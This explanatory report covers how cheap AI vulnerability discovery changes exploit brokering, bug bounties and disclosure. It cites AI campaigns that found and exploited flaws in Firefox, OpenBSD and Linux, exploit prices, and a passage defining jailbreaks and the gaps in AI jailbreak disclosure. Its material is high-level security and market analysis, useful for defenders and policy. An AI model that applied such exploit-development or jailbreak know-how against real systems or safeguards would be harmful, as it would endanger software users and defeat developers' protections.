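# How Cheaper AI Discovery Changes Vulnerability Markets and Bounties for AI Flaws

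## How flaws are found, sold, reported and used

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an attacker break its security, for example by reading private messages or taking over a machine. A defect of this kind, in software or hardware, is called a vulnerability. A vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about is also called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to prepare a fix. Knowledge of a vulnerability is worth money to makers, who want to fix it, and to spies, police forces and criminals, who want it to stay unfixed while they use it.

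For most of this trade's history, finding a serious flaw took rare skill and considerable luck. In *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, Maor Shwartz (2019) told researchers that a company could hire many specialists, spend millions and find nothing. AI models now do much of the searching, and they do it cheaply for many kinds of flaw. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) highlights an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI is upsetting the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Models can find exploitable flaws at a new speed and scale, in products that companies rushed out without designing them to be secure.

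A person who finds a flaw can sell it, report it or use it. Which option pays best depends largely on how soon someone else finds the same flaw, and cheaper searching makes that happen sooner.

### From defect to fix

A hypothetical web browser has a mistake in the code that opens images. The code uses the image size written in the file without checking it, so a file with a false size makes the browser write data past the memory it set aside.

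A person, a testing tool or an AI model first notices something suspicious in that code. The finding is only a candidate report at this point. It may well be wrong, and hardly anyone will pay for it. If the browser's maker reproduces the fault and agrees that it affects security, the finder has a confirmed vulnerability. The maker may then pay a bug bounty, a reward from a maker or sponsor for a valid private report of a flaw.

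A confirmed vulnerability may still be useless to an attacker because another protection blocks it. To find out, someone has to write an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses the vulnerability to gain something. An exploit for a browser flaw, for example, might be a picture that makes the browser run the attacker's program. A working exploit is evidence to the software's maker that the flaw deserves urgent attention. It may also interest a broker, a firm that buys exploits from finders and resells them, mostly to governments.

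Our exploit can't take over the whole phone by itself, because modern browsers open web pages inside a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The attacker needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox, and perhaps one more to keep control after a restart. Several exploits combined to take control of a well-defended target are called an exploit chain. Governments and the companies that supply them pay most for complete chains, sometimes millions of dollars, although Shwartz notes that they also buy single exploits.

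The maker then writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else and releases it, and users have to install it. Commercial firms pay staff to produce patches. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, volunteers do much of this work on nights and weekends. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, some criminal sellers keep offering an exploit for at least two years after the patch, at a lower price and often in a bundle with other old ones.

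Pesoli and colleagues separate these stages because people tend to call all of them "bugs" and then count them as if they were worth the same. The distinction also matters for discovery cost, the full cost of producing one confirmed flaw, including failed searches and checking. In words, their formula is:

discovery cost = (cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ number of candidates that prove genuine

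Suppose a search produces 100 candidate flaws at $10 each, a specialist spends $100 checking each one, and 20 are genuine. The discovery cost per genuine flaw is $11,000 divided by 20, or $550. If the candidates were free, it would fall only to $500. A model that produces candidates for almost nothing therefore lowers the discovery cost less than its price suggests, unless checking also gets cheaper or fewer of the candidates are false.

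### Selling a flaw

Selling a flaw is difficult because a buyer who has seen the details no longer needs to pay for them. Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010) describes how one broker deals with this. The researcher and the broker sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the researcher proves their identity and fills in a form describing the exploit. Netragard and its client use that description to set a price, and the researcher hands over the code only after accepting it. Netragard then tests the code, and the researcher signs over all rights and receives the money in three equal monthly instalments.

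Netragard also required exclusivity, the condition that only the seller and buyer know of the flaw. The buyer has good reason to insist on this, because anyone else who knows may report the flaw to the maker, or use it carelessly enough for a victim to notice, and the maker will then patch it.

Shwartz, who had run a brokerage called Q-recon, describes similar contracts in more detail. The buyer usually has 14 days to test the exploit against a written specification, with up to seven more if questions come up, and can reject it if it falls short. The buyer pays nothing in advance. In deals below about $100,000, the buyer usually pays in full once the exploit passes, while in larger deals the two sides split the risk. The seller may also have to provide support, such as adapting the exploit to new versions of the product or supplying a different vulnerability if the maker patches the original.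 A researcher can instead sell non-exclusive licences to several buyers, but Shwartz thinks this often works out worse because dealing with many parties is stressful and the arrangement easily fails.

While all this is happening, the flaw can lose its value even without a leak, because somebody else may find it. Independent discovery of a flaw that someone already knows is called rediscovery, or a bug collision. The rediscovery rate is the chance, per unit of time, that this happens to a flaw that is still secret. Small differences in the rate add up. At a steady 2% a month, a secret has about a 78% chance of lasting a year, while at 10% a month it has about a 28% chance. Shwartz was already warning in 2019 that zero-days were "burning" faster than before, and that a low offer could prove the better one if the flaw became worthless during the haggling.

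Shwartz lists anonymity, contacts and help with negotiation as reasons to use a broker. Q-recon charged buyers 15% or 17% on top of the price for these services. But the seller may never learn who ends up with the exploit. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who researches this market, told the Lawfare podcast that middlemen sell to other middlemen and add a markup each time. The final customer may well be a state. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China.

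Selling one's own research can be legal, but the seller has to know the local rules and the buyer. Some countries require an export licence under national laws that implement the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. On February 24, 2026, the US government sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero, which makes dealing with it legally risky (Baker McKenzie, *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, 2026). Selling someone else's work is theft. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) that Peter Williams would go to prison for selling a Russian broker at least eight exploit components stolen from his employer. People in this trade can also face threats. Shwartz closed Q-recon after what he calls an effective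 threat, made in daylight at a café.

### Reporting a flaw

Finders usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has helped finders and makers do this since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a process that begins with the finder repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. Doing nothing can be a reasonable answer if the finder is busy or the product is obsolete.

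Submitted reports go through triage, in which someone reads them, tries to reproduce the flaws and ranks them. This takes skill, because the reviewer has to reconstruct how the code behaves, decide whether an attacker could really control the input, and work out which versions have the fault. Rejecting a wrong report can take as long as confirming a correct one. While the maker works on a fix, everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret for a period called an embargo.

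An embargo gives the maker time to write and test a patch before the flaw is announced, since announcing a flaw with no remedy mostly helps attackers. But secrecy protects users only while no attacker has found the flaw independently. For that reason, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with four partner agencies, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. It also warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

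Bounty programs generally pay only for the first report of a flaw because the maker learns little from a second, even though the second finder may have done the same work. Brokers can also set this condition. Apple World Today published an offer from the broker Crowdfense to reward the first researcher to prove a working chain. Rediscovery is therefore a risk for finders who report flaws as well as for those who sell them. The reporter has to be first only on the day the report arrives, while the seller needs the flaw to stay secret through negotiation and testing, and sometimes until the last instalment is paid.

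A finder can also go through an intermediary on the defenders' side. The Zero Day Initiative's *How It Works* describes a program that takes private reports of flaws in many makers' products, offers to pay the researcher, and coordinates a patch and a public advisory.

Reporting carries the least legal risk of the three choices, but testing someone else's system can still break anti-hacking law. CISA therefore advises makers to publish a "safe harbor", a promise to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to sue over it. The U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for such research in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (2022). CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes more ordinary problems, including makers who stop responding, makers who refuse to act, and finders who lack the resources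 to see a case through.

### Using a flaw

Using a flaw means breaking into a system with it or keeping it ready in case it is needed. An attacker doesn't have to satisfy a buyer or wait in a triage queue, but does need a target, a way to deliver the exploit and a way to profit from the access. Each use also exposes the exploit to anyone watching the target's systems. Many attackers never use exploits. Pesoli and colleagues argue that they take the cheapest reliable route to their goal, and a stolen password, a deceptive email or a bribed insider often costs less than a zero-day.

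This choice carries the greatest legal risk for a private person, because unauthorized access is a crime in most countries. Calling it research does not help, because the Justice Department's policy excludes people who look for flaws in order to extort the owners.

Governments can authorize their agencies to use flaws, but they must decide when to stop. A flaw that lets an agency into a suspect's phone also leaves other people's phones open to attack. In the United States, officials weigh these two interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and decide whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the maker. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, argue that the rediscovery rate should be central to that decision. Keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else is likely to find it, but if others probably will, the agency is leaving its own citizens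 exposed for a tool that will soon stop working. Agencies have even less control over exploits they buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* warns that a seller may secretly sell an "exclusive" exploit twice, which raises the chance of early discovery and tempts the buyer to use it too soon.

### Flaws in AI models

AI systems run on ordinary software and have ordinary vulnerabilities. They also have model-safety flaws, which are repeatable ways in which an AI system causes or assists harm, whether or not a conventional security vulnerability is involved. For example, a chatbot that reliably encourages a user's delusions has a model-safety flaw. Jailbreaks are another example. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its developer tried to block through training or filters, such as instructions for a weapon. A universal jailbreak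 works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

A programmer could correct the faulty code in our browser, but a jailbreak usually can't be traced to a particular piece of code. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a model's behavior is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so its flaws are often harder to identify precisely, yet can be easy to exploit. The developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and either may stop one wording of a jailbreak but miss a similar one. It can also be unclear who should act. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness in all image and text classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method, and had to ask whom to notify, since the method's inventors had not built the affected products. A single jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure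 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that most leading AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, and that those with bounties for the most serious cases demand broad secrecy. Many smaller firms have no channel for reporting flaws at all. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found none at 36% of 264 AI vendors.

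### What cheaper discovery could change

If finding flaws becomes cheap for everyone, the change could favor selling, reporting or using them, because its effects work against one another. More flaws come up for sale, each stays secret for less time, and makers can search their own code.

More supply may lower the price of simple flaws. But Pesoli and colleagues point out that the cost of producing something limits how much of it reaches the market and does not determine what a buyer will pay. A government buying access to a phone cares whether the exploit works reliably, whether anyone else has it and what the alternatives are. If AI makes candidate reports cheap but reliable exploit chains remain hard to build, the price of those chains need not fall much.

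If flaws stay secret for less time, stockpiling them seems less attractive, and so does selling them, because an exclusive buyer is paying for the time a flaw stays secret. But an attacker who fears losing a flaw next month has a reason to use it today, so attacks could increase in the short run. Reporting does not necessarily become more attractive. A finder who reports at once has an advantage over a seller because the flaw needs to stay secret only briefly. But with ten times as many people searching, there are also far more chances that someone else reports it first and the finder earns nothing.

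The effect of makers searching for flaws in their own products is the hardest to judge. Nobody can sell, report or use a flaw that the browser company removes before release. That could leave outsiders with little to find, or it could make the few surviving flaws more valuable. The effect also depends on how many flaws makers can fix. If a maker finds a thousand flaws and repairs a hundred, attackers with similar tools may find the other nine hundred.

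Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split. Weak reports would lose value, well-documented reports that help a maker ship a fix would gain value, and working exploit chains would remain a separate, expensive trade. This is plausible, but their equations only describe a workflow and, as they acknowledge, do not model supply and demand. Their forecast depends on the capacity for checking, repair and building reliable chains staying scarce as discovery gets cheaper.

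## What tests and search campaigns show about the cost of finding a flaw

AI has made candidate vulnerability reports very cheap to produce. It has also reduced the cost of finding confirmed vulnerabilities, but by less. Models became able to write working exploits later, and the evidence on what those exploits cost is less complete.

### An early test against real bounties

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can run commands and act on the results, on flaws that organizations had already paid people to report. Many earlier tests of AI hacking used puzzles written for competitions. The researchers rebuilt 25 open-source systems as they stood before the repairs and included 40 bounties worth between $10 and $30,485. They set three tasks for each flaw. In Detect, the agent received the code and a running copy of the system and had to find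 a flaw without any hint. In Exploit, it received a description of the flaw and had to write a working attack. In Patch, it received a description and had to repair the code without breaking anything else.

The Detect task is hard to grade because an agent might find something other than the flaw the researchers had in mind. They therefore ran each submitted attack on the vulnerable system and then on a copy with that flaw repaired. If the attack worked only on the vulnerable system, it must have depended on that flaw.

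Eight agents each had up to three attempts at each task. The best at Detect was OpenAI's Codex CLI running the model o3-high, which found five of the 40 flaws. The bounties for those five came to $3,720, and the agent used an estimated $123 of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The token costs appear to be totals for all 40 tasks, so each flaw found would have cost about $25, including failed attempts. The same model in a simpler set-up used $368 of tokens and found nothing. Together, the eight agents found $9,700 worth of flaws for about $1,170.

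The apparent profit leaves out most of the costs of running such a business. The agents searched only systems known to contain a flaw somebody would pay for, and a program checked their answers for free. The original finders had already collected the money. The finds were also fairly small, averaging $744 for the best agent. Memorization is a smaller concern, since $7,920 of the $9,700 came from flaws made public after the models' training data ended.

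In early 2025, finding a flaw was harder for agents than exploiting or repairing it, and they did much better when they knew what to look for. A hint about the general type of weakness nearly doubled the value of their finds, to $18,705. Fewer than 1,000 such types exist, so a searcher with enough money could try each one as a hint. With a full description of the flaw, the best agent wrote a working exploit 67.5% of the time, and the best agents at the Patch task repaired 90% of the flaws.

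### Searching without human help

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review published in November, collected more than 50,000 sources. It rated AI systems on how much of the work a human still had to do, how often the results were right, and who could use the system. It calls a system's results "expert" if they are right as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has measured how often experts are right.

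Tests and search campaigns show that agents can now find and validate flaws in real software to this standard without human intervention. This is true of restricted systems inside AI companies, products anyone can sign up for, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. Another firm confirmed 96% of a publicly available commercial agent's findings. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports produced with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on one large codebase proved true. Open-weight models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later, so a search that only one company can run today will probably be available to almost everyone within about a year.

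These percentages measure how many of the reported flaws are real, not how many flaws the system missed, which nobody knows for real software. They also describe good systems used by competent people. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while the maintainers of the encryption library wolfSSL have confirmed 97% of theirs.

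Public records suggest that new people are looking for vulnerabilities. From January to October 2026, published vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 in 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never had one before. Lbath and colleagues caution that few records list the tool used, so they can't say how much of the change is due to AI.

### What the 2026 campaigns cost

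The browser Firefox is the most thoroughly documented public case. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which describes how AI-written reports went from unwanted "slop" to very good within a few months. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks on nearly 6,000 Firefox source files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports.

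Two sources count the successes among those reports differently. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that all 112 were real bugs. Pesoli and colleagues count 22 accepted vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity, and put the success rate at 19.6%. Both can be right, because a program can have a real mistake in it that is no use to an attacker. Someone hoping for bounties would count only the 22 as successes, even though someone tidying up code would count all 112.

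Mythos Preview then found 271 more security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The model worked within a system that Mozilla's engineers had built to generate test cases, run many searches at once, remove duplicates and track each bug through to its fix.

Anthropic did not publish the cost of the two-week Firefox search, but it did give figures for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw there that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues report making about a thousand runs at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50. People often repeat that figure as the cost of finding the flaw, but it leaves out the failed runs. Carlini and colleagues warn that it makes sense only in hindsight, because they had no way of knowing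 which runs would succeed.

$20,000 is too much to charge to one flaw, because the same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean between 24 and 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding. That range seems fairest for someone who can use every finding. Someone who wanted only a flaw as serious as the famous one might have had to pay for the whole campaign. Neither figure includes wages for the people who checked the results, and nobody has published how many of the findings were genuine vulnerabilities.

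The cost also depends heavily on the target. Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had already tested exhaustively, and found several important flaws. The example it described, a 16-year-old bug, was not critical and would be hard to exploit. *Revelio* describes a search system that scanned nine projects with two inexpensive public models for about $300, or $18 to $46 per project searched, not per flaw found. Sometimes there is little to find. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity bug in curl, according to *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a forum post that weighs the sceptics' case. In the post's assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives better value for most security work, but sceptics go too far when they say cheap models match Mythos Preview at discovery.

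All of these numbers probably make AI look somewhat better than it is. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, well-funded organizations publish their successes, and hardly anyone writes up a campaign that found nothing or overwhelmed a maintainer with false reports.

### How much a cheaper model saves

In symbols, the discovery-cost formula of Pesoli and colleagues is:

cost per confirmed flaw = (C_G + C_V) ÷ (N_c × π_s)

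Here C_G is the cost of generating candidates, C_V the cost of checking them, N_c the number of candidates and π_s the share that prove genuine. Checking costs the number of candidates times the hours each one takes times the checker's hourly cost. If we put that into the equation, N_c cancels out of the checking part:

cost per confirmed flaw = C_G ÷ (N_c × π_s) + (hours per check × hourly cost) ÷ π_s

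The price of the model affects only the part before the plus sign, so the cost of finding a flaw can't fall below the part after it, however cheap the model gets.

The Firefox campaign produced 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities. Assume the search cost $20,000, the top of the range that Pesoli and colleagues try out for a campaign of this size, and that a specialist at $150 an hour spent one hour checking each report. Checking would then cost $16,800, for a total of $36,800, or $1,673 per vulnerability. If the model were 90% cheaper, the search would cost $2,000 and checking would still cost $16,800, so the cost per vulnerability would fall by 49%, to $855. With a free model, it would be $764.

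The saving depends on how expensive checking is to begin with. Pesoli and colleagues consider half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour:

| Checking each report | Cost per flaw before | Cost per flaw after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour at $100 an hour | $1,164 | $345 | 70% |
| One hour at $150 an hour | $1,673 | $855 | 49% |
| Two hours at $250 an hour | $3,455 | $2,636 | 24% |

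A tenfold fall in model prices is plausible. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will eventually fall by a steady factor of 4.7 a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. But they borrow that rate from an estimate of how fast a given level of AI performance gets cheaper. Based on the equation, the cost of a validated finding would probably fall more slowly than that if people still do the checking.

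Better accuracy lowers the cost of finding a flaw more than a cheaper model does. If 90% of the 112 reports had been genuine vulnerabilities instead of 20%, each genuine one would have cost under $190 after the price cut, including the hour of human checking. The high confirmation rates in the November review may therefore affect discovery cost more than model prices do. A cheap but inaccurate model can end up costing more per real flaw. In 2026, the security company Forescout asked eight models to find critical flaws in OpenNDS, software that runs login pages on public Wi-Fi. In all five of their runs, four open-weight models reported flaws that were not real or not exploitable. DeepSeek 3.2, which had handled simpler test tasks for less than $0.70, found a real flaw in one run out of five.

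Checking whether a reported flaw is real is also getting cheaper. For mistakes in how a program handles memory, an existing tool can tell almost perfectly whether the fault is real, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, and models increasingly check other models' work on these. In another of Forescout's experiments, a scanning system raised 72 alerts about OpenNDS and discarded 66 of them itself. A separate agent tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four, and the last two were real. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar series of automatic checks for false positives and duplicates.

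Anthropic still paid outside specialists to review reports before sending them to maintainers. The specialists gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases, and Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to relax this review. If human review shrinks to spot checks, the minimum cost in the equation will fall too. The equation does not include the cost of repairing the flaws.

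### From a confirmed flaw to a working exploit

An exploit chain can be expensive even when confirmed flaws are cheap, because most flaws are no use in one. Pesoli and colleagues' second equation adds the cost of proving that a flaw is exploitable, then divides by the share of flaws that are. If one in ten of our $855 vulnerabilities is exploitable, each exploitable flaw costs $8,550, excluding the work of exploiting it. A chain needs several such flaws that fit together, and it has to work reliably and undetected on the versions people use.

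At the start of 2026, models were still poor at writing exploits. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox, and got two crude exploits that worked only in a test environment with security features switched off. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times.

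That number counts successful attempts, not different flaws. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, quotes Anthropic's technical documentation on what appears to be the same test. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, and without them the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. So Mythos Preview was very good at exploiting two highly exploitable flaws and mostly failed with the others. This undermines the idea that it could turn any browser bug into a weapon, but it still did much better than the earlier model, which had access to the same two bugs and hardly ever succeeded.

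Outside Firefox, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, although the model started from an existing report of the flaw and did not have to find it. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it both found a flaw and wrote an exploit giving full control of a server, with no human help after the first request. Working with researchers, it also built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the user visited a web page. But it failed to exploit any of the Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, even after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defense.

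Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to combine pieces into complete attacks worried Anthropic more than the model's skill at finding flaws. Other models soon gained it. In Forescout's tests, 93% of models failed at writing exploits in 2025, but in 2026 half wrote a simple one unaided and two, including the open-weight Kimi K2.5, wrote a harder one. In a closer comparison, on flaws in browser engines, Lbath and colleagues report that the open-weight GLM 5.3, released four months after Mythos Preview, produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

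At a 12% success rate, an exploit takes a little more than eight attempts on average, which is cheap if each attempt costs a few hundred dollars and needs no human work. But a browser engine exploit is only one part of a full exploit chain. Anthropic's published costs cover crude exploits and known flaws, not the reliable chains against fully updated phones that governments pay millions for.

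## What exploits sell for

A working exploit can sell for far more than it costs to find a flaw, but buyers and sellers rarely disclose the price. Most of the large figures in news stories are prices advertised by brokers, so it helps to check whether anyone paid them.

### Which prices to believe

Court records are the most reliable evidence of exploit prices, because they describe completed deals and a defendant or judge has usually had to accept the figures. Leaked contracts and invoices are nearly as good. A broker's public offer is much weaker evidence, because it is the most the broker claims it would pay for an exploit that meets every condition, and perhaps nobody has ever been paid that much. A listing on a criminal forum gives only the seller's asking price, for an exploit that may not exist. Estimates by journalists and industry insiders are the least reliable, because readers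 usually can't check them.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, uses a similar ranking. AI research agents gathered the figures and got some dates wrong, so they need to be used with care. But the compilation includes contracts leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. Hacking Team paid $95,000 for an exclusive Windows exploit, down from an asking price of $150,000, and $80,500 for an exclusive Adobe Reader exploit that Netragard had listed at $100,000. In 2012, a Forbes chart had put Adobe Reader exploits at $5,000 to $30,000. Either prices rose very quickly over the next two or three years or the Forbes estimate was poor.

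Forum listings show what sellers think will attract buyers. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of zero-day listings from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%, mostly through third-party add-ons. One seller offered five flaws in a single WordPress add-on, and another offered seven across a group of add-ons. These bundles could mean that such flaws have become cheap to find, although criminals also sold exploits in bundles before AI. Some deals closed in under six hours. Sellers claimed that their exploits worked on current versions of the software in only a quarter of the listings, and nobody independently confirmed the sellers' claims.

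### What a Russian broker paid Peter Williams

The best-documented recent sales are by Peter Williams, an executive who stole exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he signed contracts worth up to $4 million for at least eight components and received $1.3 million. Prosecutors had sought forfeiture of that amount in the charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). The broker promised an average of up to about $500,000 per component and paid about $162,500.

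Williams's contracts varied widely in value. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* gives the terms from a statement of facts filed with the court. Williams sold his first component in 2022 for about $240,000. He signed a $2 million contract in December 2023 and a $500,000 contract in June 2025. If the contracts totaled about $4 million, the other five components averaged roughly $250,000.

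The buyer was Operation Zero, which had announced in September 2023 that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* calculates that the $20 million is more than 100 times the average payment to Williams, and calls this gap the most important figure in the study of exploit prices.

That comparison is misleading because the $20 million was for a complete chain, while Williams sold components. He may not have sold the best ones either. Zero Day later reported that his lawyer told the court he chose the tools "least likely to create harm". The court document also states that the $2 million price was consistent with a bounty the buyer had advertised that September. Operation Zero may therefore have paid its list price for a product far below the top of the list.

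The gap between what the broker promised and what it paid is more informative. Williams had received about a third of the contract value when the FBI caught him. Some of the rest depended on the exploits continuing to work, and he probably lost the last payments when he was arrested. He may have received somewhat more than $1.3 million, which is the court document's minimum for the upfront payments alone.

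His prices were probably also low because the goods were stolen. Williams told the FBI that the theft of two of the tools had cost his employer, Trenchant, about $35 million. Prosecutors sought that amount in restitution, and the court awarded $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. These figures are estimates of lost business, not sale prices, but they suggest that a company with trusted government customers could earn much more from the same code than an anonymous seller could.

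### What brokers have offered in public

In 2015, the broker Zerodium drew press attention to exploit prices by offering $1 million for a way to break into iPhones. Fortune (2016) reported that Zerodium had halved the offer by the following year. The table below lists this offer and the main later ones. A "zero-click" exploit needs no action by the victim, while a "one-click" exploit requires one, such as opening a link.

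| Year | Broker | Product | Highest public offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | Full chain | $3 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click | $2 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, one-click | $1 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android chain | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain sent by text message | $9 million |
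| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android | $5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | WhatsApp or iMessage | $5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Safari browser | $3.5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Chrome browser | $3 million |
| 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram, full chain | $4 million |

AFCEA's *Bug Bounty Offers Big Bucks* reports the 2018 Crowdfense offer, and 9to5Mac (2019) reports Zerodium's 2019 offers. The 2024 figures come from SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The only source for the Telegram offer is the AI-made compilation. The Zerodium lists are no longer current, but in April 2026 the security entrepreneur Casey Ellis was still using the 2024 Crowdfense list as evidence of what the best exploits sell for.

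Operation Zero's $20 million offer is the hardest to interpret. SecurityWeek reported that the company had raised its price from $200,000 to $20 million. CPO Magazine's *Russian Firm Looks to Corner the Market on Mobile Zero-Day Exploits* described $200,000 as the bottom of the new range, as did the prosecutor in the Williams case. If they are right, the increase may have been much less than a hundredfold. The compilation also lists a cut in Operation Zero's offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the headline of the news story it cites for this is about a different company, a new startup offering $20 million for tools that can hack any smartphone.

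Public offers can understate market prices as well as overstate them. Operation Zero said that most of its competitors had not updated their lists in some time and already paid more than their listed prices for the best exploits. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim has some independent support. One research firm told the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that it charged three to five times Zerodium's listed prices. The firm may have been selling directly to final customers, whereas Zerodium's list gives the prices a middleman pays its suppliers.

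### What the buyer pays for

A RAND study suggests that the work behind an exploit explains rather little of its price. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, examined about 200 exploits from before the current AI models. According to Threatpost, developers finished 71% of them within 30 days, and only 10% took more than 90. The study found that demand mattered more than labor or complexity. An exploit could be valuable because it used the only known flaw in a product, or because a customer needed it by a certain date. blkstone (2017), in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, quotes the study's conclusion that the buyer often decides the price, regardless of how long the flaw took to find.

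If RAND is right, cheaper discovery lowers prices mainly by adding sellers. A researcher who uses AI to cut the cost of developing an exploit by 90% can charge the same as before, as long as few others can supply a substitute.

Buyers also pay for reliability on the versions their targets use. The security researcher Charlie Miller published an early example in 2007. One US agency offered him $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000 for the same exploit. When Crowdfense launched its program in 2018, it agreed to evaluate only fully functional exploits.

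Exclusivity can double an exploit's asking price. In 2024 a forum seller asked half a bitcoin, about $30,000, for an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software, and one bitcoin for exclusive rights. But buyers have no sure way to enforce exclusivity. Trenchant's tools were meant only for the US government and selected allies. After Williams, a Trenchant executive, sold some to the Russian buyer Operation Zero, it passed some on to at least one unauthorized user, according to US officials quoted in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams kept selling even after he noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians.

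The third thing a buyer pays for is upkeep. A routine software update can break an exploit even if the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, so someone has to test the exploit after each update and repair it if it breaks. In one contract, Williams agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Upkeep can cost much more on well-defended products. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of work a month, or $2.4 million a year. He claims that upkeep on such products costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months, but he gives no data for this, and his own example would take almost three years to reach that point. Still, the total cost of a $7 million chain can vary greatly depending on whether the buyer or the seller pays for repairs.

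### Payment by instalments

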